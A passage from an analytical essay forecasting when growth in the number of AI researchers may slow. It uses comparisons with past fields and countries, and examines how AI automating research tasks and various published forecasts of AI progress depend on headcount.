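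If AI is compared with the science of a single country, fast growth lasted 12 years in Britain, 20 in China and 70 in American physics. Counted from 2012, the same spans would end AI's fast growth in 2024, 2032 or 2082. That range is too wide to be useful as a forecast, but the causes are a better guide than the dates. Growth in these cases depended on a few large funders, and where one cut back, as in physics, growth slowed within a few years.

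Two young fields slowed after about 15 to 20 years of fast growth. If AI follows the same pattern, its growth would slow between 2027 and 2032. This estimate is probably too early, because several other young fields were still growing fast when the counts ended.

American physics doctorates doubled 6.7 times before 1970. The number of AI authors has doubled between 1.7 and 2.9 times since 2011, so matching physics would take another 3.8 to 5.0 doublings, or 17 to 37 years. If AI instead grew for as many years as physics did, its growth would last until about 2081.

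Another way to forecast growth, without using historical cases, is to assume that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will take over AI research, uses this rule of thumb to justify trusting the trend in AI's performance on long tasks for a few more years, but not for thirty. Applied to the number of AI researchers, the rule gives about 14 more years of fast growth, to between 1.8 and 4.3 million researchers in 2040. In 1970 it would have given American physics another seventy years of fast growth, but that growth ended around then.

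Young fields seem the closest match for where AI's recruits come from, and single countries seem the closest match for how its funding could fail. Both comparisons make the 2030s a plausible time for a marked slowdown in the growth of AI's research workforce. But they rest on five cases, and in two of them, Britain and China, the workforce is still growing.

### Pay, new countries and failed forecasts

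Companies that want more AI researchers can hire them from other fields by offering higher pay. This is a good reason to expect the next doubling or two, since doubling the field once more takes 500,000 people, or 5% of the world's researchers. The three doublings after that would take 10%, 20% and 40%. A fifth would take 80%, but AI would already employ 80% of researchers, leaving only 20% to hire. Recruiting is easier when job markets in other fields are weak. Hecht notes that optics did better than most of physics in the 1970s, and that physicists from harder-hit specialties moved into it.

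Growth may also come from new countries, as it came from China when the early leaders slowed. India has the second-largest group in Zeki's data, but only about 3.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. At the American density, India would have about 940,000, more than all 21 listed countries have now. Reaching that number would take decades of building universities and employers, and India loses more AI researchers to other countries than any other country on the list. In science as a whole, newcomers have delayed saturation but have not restored the earlier growth rate.

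Migration between countries does not change the world total, but it affects where a ceiling limits growth. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. The United States still has the most AI researchers and developers, but it will have to rely more on people it trains itself.

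Forecasts of saturation have a poor record, which is a fair reason to doubt them. Gastfriend points out that in 1961 Price believed science was already reaching saturation. According to Digital Scholarship's summary, an article by Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim finds that scientific publications have kept growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. The article examined only publications, though, and the number of researchers has grown more slowly than the number of papers. Forecasts of continued growth have failed just as badly, as the expected shortage of physicists shows. The record therefore supports a wide range of saturation dates more than an early or a late one.

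### When AI systems do part of the research

The calculations above treat the number of researchers as a measure of research effort. That was never exact, and AI is making it less so. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a simple way to express the change. If AI systems can do a fraction f of the tasks in AI research, and do them so fast that they never hold up the work, people can concentrate on the rest. The labour available for each remaining task is then

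L / (1 − f)

where L is the number of human researchers. METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, guesses that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, so that each researcher did the work of 1.3 to 2. If f rose from a third to nine-tenths, the factor would rise from 1.5 to 10. That is 2.7 doublings of effort without a single new hire, as much as the field's growth would add in 12 to 20 years.

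Developers' self-reported figures suggest that f is rising, but they are hard to interpret. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, has recently doubled about every month. Epoch values this use at the prices that outside customers pay. The underlying records presumably come from OpenAI, since outsiders cannot watch its staff at work. Usage measures how much computation the agents consume, which is a poor guide to how much research they complete. At that pace it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, so this exponential growth must also slow soon.

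Researchers may overestimate how much AI helps them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites an Anthropic survey in which researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity, and a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

More simulated researchers may also add less than the formula implies. Many experiments have to run one after another, and a result does not arrive sooner because more agents are waiting for it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes scenarios in which this limit prevents, slows or has no effect on the acceleration after AI automates research. It adds that the agents could speed up research in other ways, for example by improving faster than people can at choosing experiments.

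National statistics will show little of the work done by AI agents. Governments count people, so someone who plans the work of fifty agents counts as one researcher. Bloom and colleagues instead divide research spending by a wage, which would convert money spent on agents into additional "effective researchers". If companies replace some staff with agents, the government headcount could fall while the number of effective researchers rises sharply. A levelling-off in headcount, which in 1970 meant fewer people doing physics, would then no longer mean that less research was being done.

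### Headcount in forecasts of AI progress

Several recent forecasts use the growth of the research workforce as an input. They differ widely in how much they think it matters.

METR's model assumes that human labour in AI research doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. These rates are guesses, drawn partly from other forecasts, though the later one happens to match the slower estimate of growth in AI authors since the early 2010s. The model also assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Labour has only 12 to 35% of the combined weight of labour and computing in the model. Before any effect of automation, an eightfold rise in staff by 2029 would therefore multiply research output by 1.2 to 2.1, while the growth in computing would multiply it by 4 to 12. METR's median forecast of 99% automation of AI research in about 2032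 already allows for a sharp slowdown in hiring.

Doubling every year is fast even for a leading company. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates from Epoch's data that OpenAI's staff grows 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold. On those data OpenAI would reach 7,400 employees in 2027, but the post's combined estimate gives that number for 2025. By hiring people who are already AI researchers, a leading company can keep growing long after the field has slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 10,000 employees in 2025, a fiftieth of the field.

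Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the longest tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Their main model treats computing power as the only input and leaves out researchers. If computing grows as slowly as OpenAI has projected, AI systems would reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. In a variant that includes staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth in task length by about 45%, instead of 50%. This implies that staff growth accounts for only a tenth of the progress in that variant, so a complete hiring freeze would slow progress by about 10%. Whitfill and colleagues also think hiring and computing would probably slow together, because the same investment pays for both.

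Slower growth in both inputs also lengthened the forecast in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* by about a year compared with an earlier version. The paper lists recruiting pipelines, chips, energy and investment among the things that could run short.

People matter far more to Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They measure labour as the number of people in computing occupations and assume that output depends on labour and computing power as

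Y = A K^0.2 L^0.8

where K is the stock of computing power. The exponents come from the share of their income that research organisations spend on staff, about 80%. If K doubles every two years and L grows by 10% a year, computing adds about 7% to the yearly growth of output and people about 8%. A hiring freeze would then halve progress. Part of the disagreement with Whitfill and colleagues comes from what each counts as output. Papers and patents, which Douglas and Verstyuk find doubling every ten years, are things people write. Performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, has doubled every two and a half to three years, and there the formula fits less well unless computing devoted to AI grew much faster than they assumed.

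*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats growth in human research effort as almost negligible next to growth in AI research effort. It estimates that human effort grows by at most 4% a year and will eventually be limited by population growth, which is about 1% and falling. It estimates that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, assuming that the thinking AI systems can do grows in proportion to their computing power. The 4% comes from Bloom and colleagues' measure of effective researchers, while the number of actual researchers grows at about 3%. Using 3% instead would not affect the comparison, because the estimated growth rate for AI effort is about 600 times higher. But the comparison depends entirely on counting computation as research, and running more copies of an AI system doesn't help with a task it cannot do.

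Past headcounts matter most in the argument about whether AI research could accelerate by itself once AI systems do all of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort had to grow to achieve it, and use the number of human researchers in the field to measure effort. If software doubles in efficiency more often than effort doubles, they conclude, AI systems that improve their own software could speed up with no new hardware. Forethought, a research group, estimates the returns to research in a similar way in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

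One example shows how much the choice of headcount matters. Between 2012 and 2017, the computation needed to run image-recognition programs of a given quality halved every 15 months. Dividing the doubling time of effort by 15 months gives the number of times software efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. Acceleration requires this number to be above 1.

| Measure of effort | Doubling time | Software doublings per doubling of effort |
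|---|---|---|
| People publishing AI research, corrected | 4.5–7.5 years | 3.6–6.0 |
| Authors of AI preprints on arXiv | 2.3 years | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's staff, growing 1.6-fold a year | 1.5 years | 1.2 |
| Staff doubling every year | 1 year | 0.8 |

None of these ratios is an estimate of the true value, because the periods do not match and researchers also had more computing power for their experiments each year. But the ratio is below 1 if it counts only the staff of a company whose staff doubles every year, and well above 1 if it counts everyone who publishes. The case for counting only company staff is that a few companies now produce most of the best models, but those companies also build on methods that anyone can publish.
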